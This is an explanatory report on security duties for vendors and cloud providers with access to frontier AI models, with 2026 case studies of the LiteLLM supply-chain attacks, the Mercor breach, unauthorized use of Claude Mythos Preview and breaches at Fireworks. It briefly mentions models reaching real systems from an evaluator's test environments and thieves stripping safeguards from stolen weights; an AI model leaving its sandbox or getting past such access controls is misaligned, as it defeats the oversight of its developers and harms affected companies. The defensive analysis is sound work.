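# Security obligations for vendors and cloud providers with access to frontier AI models

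## Who outside an AI developer can reach its models, and what they are asked to protect

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and they rely on other firms for much of their work. They rent data centres, buy training data from contractors, send unreleased models to outside testers and sell access through other companies' clouds. Each of these outside firms, or vendors, gains some access to the models, the data or the systems around them, and several breaches in 2026 began at a vendor. Vendor security obligations are the duties that developers, laws and standards place on vendors to keep attackers from exploiting that access.

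A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's involvement. Most users have no access to the weights. They send requests to an endpoint, the network address where a running model accepts them, and get its output back. Each request includes a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who or what is asking. Programmers call this connection an API (application programming interface), so "API access" means using a model without having a copy of it.

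In October 2023, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models only with Microsoft and gave other outsiders API access, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the models became available on all three clouds after Microsoft's exclusive licence ended. Clouds and developers divide the work in several ways, so a model's availability on a cloud does not show who controls its weights.

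### What each kind of firm holds

A cloud provider owns the data centres in which a developer trains, stores or serves its models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's training and inference software (inference is the running of a trained model) in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot inspect the working copy that AWS holds.

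Other routes to the same models put different companies in charge of security. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a separate product for which Anthropic runs the models and AWS handles only sign-in, access control and billing. Microsoft's Foundry service processes Claude requests in Azure, its cloud, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the operator of the inference. The newest route is an AWS product named AI Factories. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported on 2 December that regulated companies can now use it to run Claude in their own data centres on machines that AWS operates. AWS also lists OpenAI's models for AI Factories.

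| Route to Claude | Where the model runs | Who operates it | Whose account the customer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS accounts closed to Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages | Anthropic | AWS |
| Microsoft Foundry | Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| AWS AI Factories | The customer's data centre | AWS | AWS |

An inference provider runs models for customers and returns the outputs. On Bedrock, AWS is both the cloud provider and the inference provider. Elsewhere, the inference provider may be a smaller hosting company that rents its machines from a cloud provider. Either way, the inference provider needs the weights in a form its machines can use, and it handles customers' prompts and the model's outputs.

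Training-data contractors pay people to write, rate and correct the examples from which a model learns. They seldom need the model's weights, but they hold data and the instructions for working on it, and those instructions reveal something about how the developer trains its models. In 2025 Business Insider found that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder open to the public with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that Business Insider found no sign of malicious use. The study, for the British defence institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had financial support from Google.

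Evaluation firms such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test models for dangerous abilities, deceptive behaviour or weak safeguards. What they hold varies more than for any other class. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access the tester sends requests and reads the answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune it.
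- White-box access opens everything, including weights and training data.

Deeper access allows better tests, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access", in some cases to versions without safety measures. A developer therefore cannot eliminate the security risk by only letting testers query the model through an endpoint. But weights shared with outsiders can leak. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

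An early-access partner can use a model that has not been generally released and may never be. The partner typically has credentials for a working endpoint but does not have the weights. If the developer has withheld the model because of what it can do, a stolen key to that endpoint is worth more than a key to a product anyone can buy.

Suppliers of software and analytics may never work with a model directly and still hold credentials or information that could help an intruder reach it. LiteLLM, for example, is a library of ready-made code that programmers build into their own products to send requests to many companies' models. The sample code in LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle* places the customer's AWS access key where the library can read it. The same public page gives the exact identifier of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. The identifier does not grant access by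 itself, but an intruder who already has a credential needs to know which model to request. A supplier that sees how a developer names and lays out its systems can reveal this information without leaking any passwords.

### Why the losses differ

Nobody can recall stolen model weights. NTIA, a US government agency that studied models whose weights anyone may download, observed that running a model on one's own computers limits other people's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true when a thief runs a stolen copy on other machines, and the thief can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

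Access to an endpoint is different because the owner can end it by cancelling the credential, though this doesn't undo what the intruder has already done. That may include distillation, which means training an imitation model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models. Someone also has to notice the intrusion before the owner can cancel the credential. Hurel and colleagues describe access to the computing infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. In their ratings, which they call indicative, it scores "high" both for stolen credentials and for access that outlives its purpose.

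Leaked methods help a thief more slowly than leaked weights do. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a weight file gives a thief one model, ready to use, while a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To show what such methods are worth, they report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also point out that a method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though such a thief can sell it to someone who has them. Methods are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and each contractor who needs to know one adds another place it can leak from.

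Leaks also help intruders who have no interest in building a rival model. Test results show them which safeguards failed, and system names and network layouts shorten their search. Nearly all the effort to protect weights has to go into preventing theft. For endpoints, quickly detecting and cancelling unauthorized access matters almost as much as preventing it, and for methods, the most useful step is to tell fewer people.

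### Keys, tokens and the division of labour in a cloud

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with its requests. The service treats anyone who sends the key as its rightful user, so if someone pastes it into a shared file, every reader of that file can use it until the owner cancels it. Some services instead accept signed requests, in which the program sends a signature computed with a secret key but never the key itself. AWS offers both signed requests and simpler tokens for Claude.

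An OAuth token lets one application act inside another on a user's behalf without knowing the user's password. The user approves the connection once, and the token keeps working in the background. In August 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had stolen such tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers took large volumes of data and searched it for more credentials, including AWS keys.

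Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. It does much less against a stolen API key or OAuth token, because programs use these without a person present to provide a second proof.

Cloud companies divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud (buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs its services) and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud (the customer's data, users and permissions). Under that split, a customer is responsible for its own leaked key. The split covers only AWS and the customer, but a frontier model on Bedrock also involves the model's developer. AWS's obligations to that developer have to come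 from the contract between them.

### The three duties

Segmentation means dividing systems so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the others. For example, a vendor might keep a separate network for each developer it serves, with no route from its office email to any of them.

Credential security means making credentials hard to steal, limited in what they allow and quick to cancel. For example, an office might give its cleaners a card that works only on weekday evenings, and cancel it the day their contract ends. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

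A control is auditable if an outsider can check whether it worked, using evidence that the audited firm cannot quietly alter. A shop till with a sealed paper roll meets this standard, because the cashier can add sales to the roll but not rewrite it, and the owner can compare it with the cash in the drawer. A vendor's own statement that it keeps logs does not. The tools for auditing AI companies are immature. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh by importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

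### One request and one copy of the weights

Suppose a bank employee asks Claude, through Bedrock, to summarise a contract. The bank's application sends the request to a library such as LiteLLM, which uses the bank's AWS key. Credential security and segmentation both first apply at this step. The key should permit only calls to that model, and it should expire. Segmentation matters because an attacker who has tampered with the library can read whatever else is on the same machine.

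The library sends the request to Bedrock's endpoint, where AWS checks the credential and its permissions. The model runs in the closed AWS account and returns its response. AWS has to keep each customer's data separate from other customers' data and inaccessible to its own staff. AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog describes a newer Bedrock engine, Mantle, whose design removes "any technical means" for AWS operators to reach customer data. This promise to customers covers only their data, so the developer still needs to know whether those operators can reach the model weights.

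The evidence needed to investigate an incident is split between companies. The bank can switch on AWS's activity log to see which of its users called the model. Anthropic sees neither the Bedrock logs nor the prompts and answers. This protects the bank's privacy, but it also means Anthropic must rely on AWS or the bank to learn that someone has misused its model. If the bank had chosen Claude Platform on AWS, AWS would have checked its credentials and Anthropic would have run the request on its own systems, so an investigator would need records from both companies.

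Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* summarises earlier RAND work, which lists five settings where model weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public API and on-premises deployment. A single model can pass through all five. The developer first trains it in a data centre, which may belong to a cloud provider. Researchers, and perhaps a white-box evaluator, then work with it. At this stage, segmentation means separating the machines that can read the weights from the rest of the network.

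Next, the developer delivers the model to AWS, which keeps one deployment account per developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The developer can't enter any of these accounts. Auditability matters most at this step because the developer must rely on evidence from AWS or an auditor to learn how well AWS guards its copy of the model. AI Factories add another location, a building that belongs to the customer. AWS says that its Nitro hardware and firmware keep everyone, including AWS, out of the workloads there. Such a claim depends on confidential computing, which runs programs in a part of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

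Any firm along either path may use sub-vendors. The usual way to bind them is a flow-down clause, which requires a vendor to impose its own duties on its sub-vendors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its draft rules for protecting models against the most capable states.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Incident reports are the closest evidence available of whether vendors carry out these duties. They show which route into a developer's systems worked and which control failed. They do not show how common such failures are, and Hurel and colleagues note that disclosure of incidents involving frontier models remains limited. Breach statistics do measure how often failures occur, but they come mostly from ordinary companies with less valuable secrets.

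Expert standards set out what specialists think would stop a given attacker, based more on informed judgement than on measurement. Laboratory attacks on chips provide firmer evidence, because extracting a secret from protected hardware shows that the protection has a flaw, whether or not any criminal has exploited it. Laws, codes and contracts establish a firm's obligations and to whom it owes them, but not whether it meets them. Audits check this directly, but only for the systems and period examined.

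## Incident reports: from a poisoned software library to a restricted model

In March and April 2026, a series of break-ins spread from one organisation to the next. Criminals tampered with a security scanner, used it to steal the publishing keys for the software library LiteLLM, and released versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers they were installed on. Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI developers, then confirmed a breach that it linked to LiteLLM. In April, a group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only a limited number of companies because of the model's hacking ability. Information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped the group find the model.

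The evidence is much better for the start of this chain than for the end. LiteLLM and the registry that distributed its software have published detailed accounts of what happened. Most of what is known about the size of Mercor's loss comes from the attackers, and the Mythos story depends on one unnamed person and documents that reporters saw.

### How attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM

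Python programmers usually download libraries such as LiteLLM as packages from a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Attackers who get a malicious version of a popular package into the registry can reach everyone who installs it. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack.

LiteLLM was itself compromised through software it relied on. It used a scanner called Trivy to check its code for security problems. On 19 March a criminal group named TeamPCP took over an automated account and used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. LiteLLM ran the scanner inside its build system, which automatically tests and publishes each new version of its software.

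In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blamed three weaknesses in that system. It downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, so it accepted the malicious one. All the steps ran in one shared environment, where Trivy could read information meant for other steps. That environment also held the keys for publishing LiteLLM, which did not expire. The malicious version of Trivy stole these keys, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI.

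Both segmentation and credential security failed here. The scanner had to read LiteLLM's code, but it didn't need access to the keys used to publish it. If LiteLLM had run scanning and publishing in separate environments, the scanner could not have reached those keys. Short-lived keys would also have helped, because a thief has to use them almost immediately. PyPI offers a publishing method that uses short-lived keys, and LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

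Once installed, the malicious versions searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. They sent what they found to a web address that imitated one of LiteLLM's own. Deleting the package did not undo the theft, so LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC on 24 March and says PyPI blocked the packages after "about 40 minutes". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes. Integrity360, a security company, says the block came at 13:38, which would make the exposure about three hours.

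The 40-minute figure cannot be right. It would put the block at 11:19, but according to Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, discovered it at 11:48. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's staff imposed the block, so their figure is the best one. LiteLLM was also more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, telling users to suspect any copy installed before 16:00 UTC, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

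During those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. One company's build system may download the same package many times a day, so this is not a count of victims. PyPI's staff compared the download count with LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installs fetched whatever version was newest. Users who had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had told their systems to install one fixed version, did not receive the malware. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package had pinned its components, and the company reported that customers who used it were unaffected.

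### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. According to Fortune (2026), the company's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it is valued at $10 billion. By 1 April, Mercor had confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a running report on the attacks, called this the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

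The breach of Mercor is therefore well established, and Mercor itself linked it to LiteLLM. The size of the theft is far less certain. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered 4 terabytes of data for auction. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users' CVs and personal details, and 3 terabytes of files such as video interviews and identity documents.

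Lapsus$ also published a sample, reportedly containing messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, and records from a ticketing system. If the sample is genuine, the group had some of Mercor's internal data, but this doesn't prove it had the other terabytes, and a group selling stolen data has a reason to exaggerate. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* adds that it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, because researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP. Lapsus$ may have obtained credentials from TeamPCP or found its own way in. In the second case, better protection against malicious packages would not have stopped the theft.

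The main question for the developers is whether the attackers got data about their models. Fortune mentioned what it called unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. This matters for the Mythos case because the group there is supposed to have used this kind of information.

Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). This is weak evidence because the source is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. Even if the summary is accurate, Meta's decision would not prove that attackers had taken its data, since a customer might reasonably stop sending data to a supplier while it is still unclear whether any was taken.

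Which duty failed at Mercor depends on how much of the attackers' claim is true. A machine that runs LiteLLM needs keys for AI models, but not access to identity documents or a company's source code. If credentials stolen from such a machine gave the attackers access to those documents and the source code, Mercor had failed to segment its systems and had given the machine far more access than its task required. If the attackers got only some chat messages and tickets, the failure was smaller. Mercor's customers could settle this only with reliable records from Mercor of which files the attackers had opened.

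### How outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos. They had started on the day Anthropic announced its plan to release the model to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg cited documents its reporters had viewed and a person familiar with the matter, who feared reprisal.

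Fortune (2026) relayed more of Bloomberg's account two days later. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access. It guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it added that it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic said this one day after Bloomberg's story, while it was still investigating, so this is an early statement rather than a finding. It did not confirm that the group had used the model, that a contractor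 had helped, or that the Mercor breach had played any part.

Many outlets carried the story, but this adds little confirmation, since Fortune and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) both credit Bloomberg. Some accounts also disagree. Tom's Hardware wrote that the contractor's employee opened the model to colleagues, whereas Fortune described the contractor as one member of the group. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* placed the group in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. The difference matters to a vendor because access shared among colleagues would be a problem with its own staff, while access shared among forum members would mean that one employee had let in strangers.

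The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks and asked Mythos for simple things such as websites. The group's claim could be checked against a complete log of its requests. Reports describe the group using a running model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off its access.

If Bloomberg's account is correct, the main failure was in credential security. A contractor's access should not work on a restricted model unless the contractor's task requires that model. If the system checks this for each person and each model, guessing the model's location does not give an outsider access. The reported access suggests that the vendor environment relied at least partly on people not knowing where to look, which is poor protection because names and addresses tend to get out.

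Detection also seems to have failed. Bloomberg reported that the group used the model from the day of the announcement until at least 21 April. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", so the company may have learned of the access from journalists, though it could have suspected it earlier. In either case, the use took place in a vendor's environment, and Anthropic's ability to investigate depended on the records available there.

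The link between Mercor and Mythos is the weakest part of the chain. It rests on Bloomberg's reporting, according to which the leaked information only made the model's location easier to guess. The group might have guessed correctly without it. The contractor's access looks more important, since knowing the location is of little use to someone who can't get in.

### How many organisations were exposed

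The most widely repeated estimate of the damage appeared nearly five months after the LiteLLM attack. On 11 August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had "potentially exposed" more than 2,500 organisations (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). Other figures measure different things (Corgea, 2026; Paganini, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*; Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*).

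| Who counted | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines | Potential exposure through LiteLLM |
| StepSecurity, cited by Corgea | 2,186 organisations and 78,330 secrets | TeamPCP's activity from 19 to 24 March |
| Resecurity, cited by Paganini | 2,038 code repositories | Credentials exposed in the LiteLLM attack |
| Otto | More than 1,000 organisations | Organisations compromised in TeamPCP's supply-chain attacks |

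StepSecurity's count starts from the attack on Trivy, five days before anyone could have installed the malicious LiteLLM. Some of the 2,186 organisations it counted may have lost their credentials in another way, so Corgea warns against attributing all of them to LiteLLM. Resecurity counted repositories, the folders that hold a project's code, and one company may own hundreds of them.

Exposure is also different from a breach. An exposed organisation had credentials where the malware could take them, but criminals may never have used them, or the organisation may have cancelled them in time. That would explain why more than 2,500 organisations could be exposed through LiteLLM alone, while Otto's figure for all of TeamPCP's attacks is only "more than 1,000". OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), another AI-generated summary, blurred this distinction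 by turning CloudSEK's estimate of exposure into a statement that the attack had been "impacting over 2,500 organizations". CloudSEK, StepSecurity and Resecurity also sell security services and benefit when customers take such attacks seriously, so their counting methods deserve a close look.

*Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two men on 26 August with a combined 14 offences and allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. A trial might produce better evidence about who used the stolen credentials.

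### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM began to separate the stages of its build system, replace permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones and sign its releases, but it published malware again in October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the new attack to a mistake on 27 May, when an employee uploaded to a public code repository a file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal tools. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it, and an intruder used it on 10 October.

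The tool was an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to code. To do this, it held a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers, although LiteLLM could have given the tool its own limited token. As is usual with stolen tokens, multi-factor authentication did not prevent the attacker from using it.

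The intruder then collected more tokens, including those of two engineers, and looked mainly for keys to AI models. LiteLLM's strict approval rules for changes to its release process slowed the attack by blocking a malicious change the intruder proposed. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch those rules off.

LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in its office before a release could be published. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway.

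On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). The signature could not protect customers because it showed only that the release came from LiteLLM's own system, which the intruder controlled. Activity logs did not stop the attack either. Jensen and Wang believe the intruder used several people's tokens to make the log entries look ordinary. The company discovered the malicious release more than an hour after it had gone out, by which time the intruder had held the owner's token for eleven days.

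PyPI froze the release after an hour and 43 minutes. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz recognised this as a known type of crime, in which thieves run AI models on a victim's account and leave the victim to pay. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

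The October attack is better documented than the Mythos case and is the clearest example of how one neglected credential can defeat several other controls. It also shows the limits of fast detection as a defence. LiteLLM and PyPI removed the package faster than PyPI had in March, but the attacker still had time to collect credentials and start trying them.

### What case reports cannot show

A developer cannot use these reports to estimate how likely its vendors are to suffer a breach, because nobody has published a list of all vendors with access to frontier models, including those that had no incident. The same gap makes it hard to judge individual controls. Users who pinned LiteLLM's version avoided the malware in March, which is good evidence that pinning works against this type of attack. For most other controls, there is no comparable group of companies that faced the same attack with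 the control in place.

Reports of near misses would help, but companies rarely have a reason to publish them. LiteLLM has published two. In May, after attackers published a malicious version of a package from the AI company Mistral, LiteLLM explained that it was safe because its software did not use that package. It had also disclosed a fault, dated 18 March and of "unknown" duration, that could write customers' API keys into activity logs in readable form. The fault is relevant to anyone who writes logging rules, because a log that records credentials gives intruders another place to steal them.

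Whether an attack is ever reported can also depend on luck. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch found the March malware because a bug made it start so many copies of itself that the computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes hundreds of automated accounts flooding the public discussion of the problem within about an hour. If the attackers had tested their code better, the malicious versions might have stayed available much longer.

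Many victims are never publicly identified. According to Hartman, Mercor was the only company that had officially confirmed a breach through LiteLLM a week after the March attack, although Mercor itself spoke of thousands of victims. Some victims were still unaware of the malware in August, according to Paganini.

The public cases also overrepresent intruders who don't keep their access secret. Lapsus$ advertised the Mercor data for sale, and the Mythos story came out because someone talked to a reporter. An intelligence service that copied a model's weights would do neither. Such secret theft is the most serious threat that vendor security has to address and the least likely to produce an incident report.

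## Incident reports: a hosting company and a testing contractor

Two vendors that work directly with AI models also had serious security failures in 2026. In October, criminals twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, an inference provider, and took data belonging to Notion and the coding company Cursor. Uber lost the driver's licence records of nearly 150,000 people, very probably in the first of these breaches. Earlier in the year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had reached real companies' systems from test environments at Irregular, an evaluation firm. Those environments should not have been connected to the internet.

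Several of the companies involved have published their own accounts, with dates, so readers can see how long each step took and where the accounts disagree. This is not possible for the Mythos case.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July. It mainly serves open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a thief would gain little by stealing most of the models it hosts. But customers also give Fireworks their data, keys to their own systems and sometimes models they have trained.

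On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder used them to read settings for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored so that the jobs could reach other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

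It revised this on 9 November, after hiring Unit 42, an investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets [credentials], datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

David describes the "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights, which could mean models still in training or copies with some files missing. A thief can run a partly trained model or continue its training, but a copy with missing files may be useless. In either case, the credentials that gave access to customer accounts also gave access to the place where some customers' weights were stored.

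The second breach began at a sub-vendor, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach the machines and run an unauthorized program on them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists internal company data, invoices, payment histories and datasets among the losses. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data.

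Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, but it did not say who was behind the second breach. As of mid-November, it had not explained how the first intruder got the company's internal credentials, so customers could not tell whether Fireworks had closed the original way in.

The first breach was mainly a failure of credential security, since one company's internal credentials opened the accounts of several customers. The second was a failure of segmentation, because customer data was accessible from Fireworks' development machines. Engineers use these machines to try things out, and companies usually guard them less closely than the systems that serve customers. Without that access, the break-in at the sub-vendor would have exposed some of Fireworks' own work but no customer data.

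### Uber's drivers

Uber told US state authorities that a service provider had warned it on 9 October about stolen credentials. Intruders had used the credentials to access images of driver's licences and text extracted from them. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*, attributes the count of 149,346 people whose data was exposed to a filing in Texas on 13 November.

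Uber's notice did not name the provider, but the news site TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach*, writes that Uber has confirmed this, while Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, writes that it has not. The dates support TechCrunch's identification. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that the intruder accessed Uber's data on 7 October, one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials.

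Uber had built a separate cloud storage area for the provider's work, and it says the stolen credentials gave access to none of its other systems. This segmentation limited the loss to what was in that area, which included copies of nearly 150,000 people's licences. Delgado recommends deleting such copies once the vendor has finished with them, which would have left less to steal.

Uber's security team was monitoring the storage but received no alert, "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials". Delgado suggests looking for unusual behaviour instead, such as a login from a new place or an unusually large download. This would help most with vendors whose work is regular. But a vendor that processes thousands of licence images on an ordinary day could lose many of them before the volume looked unusual.

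If the provider was Fireworks, the intruder took Uber's data after Fireworks discovered the misuse but two days before it told Uber. Uber cut its connections to the provider as soon as it heard, so a warning on 6 October might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known that day which customers were affected, so to warn Uber in time it might have had to warn many customers who turned out to be safe.

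The people whose licences were stolen waited much longer to be notified. Uber's investigation established on 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal data, but the company's notice is dated 10 November, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber said it had found no misuse of the data.

### Cursor's key and a tampered copy of Claude Code

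Cursor makes an AI-assisted code editor. Its post *An update on our recent security incident* explains how one key the company had issued to Fireworks led to an attack on Cursor's users.

The key gave read-only access to a storage area through which Cursor shared data with Fireworks. The files were records of sessions with AI coding agents, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. A small number contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

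The attacker used those credentials to get into several online services that Cursor's staff used, and found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the system Cursor's users download extensions from. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor says at most 5,000 users might have received one.

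Anthropic's users were at risk because one outside company had given a key to another, although Anthropic did not publish these copies and the attack did not exploit a flaw in its product. A developer that checks only its own vendors would not have found that key.

Cursor says fewer than 0.01 per cent of its customers had API credentials in the exposed records. Even one stolen credential can do a lot of damage if it opens a service where the thief can find others. In the second LiteLLM compromise, for example, the intruder used one uncancelled key to reach more powerful credentials. Assessing the harm therefore requires finding out what each leaked credential opens, as well as how many were leaked.

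The attacker never reached the separate system that Cursor uses to build and release its own program. Without that separation, the attacker might have been able to tamper with the program, and far more than 5,000 people could have received malware.

Cursor acknowledged its own part in the incident, which it said involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Afterwards it restricted more of its vendors' credentials so that they work only from the intended network. This suggests that the stolen key had worked from anywhere. A restricted key would not have worked from the attacker's own computer, but an intruder already inside Fireworks' network could still have used it.

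Cursor also cancelled the key, moved all its inference away from Fireworks and replaced every credential in its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. To be safe, it temporarily switched off more services than the evidence required, which disrupted some features. The last attacker activity it saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked.

### Seven days at Notion

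Notion makes software for shared notes and documents. It used Fireworks to serve open-weight models in its product and to sort AI conversations by type for its Insights feature, which showed customers how they were using AI. Notion's advisory (2026) dates each step of its response, so readers can see what a customer like Notion can do quickly and what it has to wait for.

| Date | What happened | Time since first notice |
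|---|---|---|
| 2 November, evening | Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of its data | None |
| 3 November, morning | Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks | Less than a day |
| 4 November | Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks | 2 days |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved | 4 days |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed the final affected dataset | 6 days |
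| 9 November | Notion contacted the affected customers | 7 days |

Notion could disconnect overnight because it didn't need anyone's help. Only Fireworks could work out what Notion had lost, so it took Notion six days to find out.

The first notice also made the breach look less serious than it was. Notion checked the data that Fireworks had described and found only artificial test data, but disconnected as a precaution. If it had waited for signs that customers were affected, it would have stayed connected until at least 6 November. The final dataset included transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

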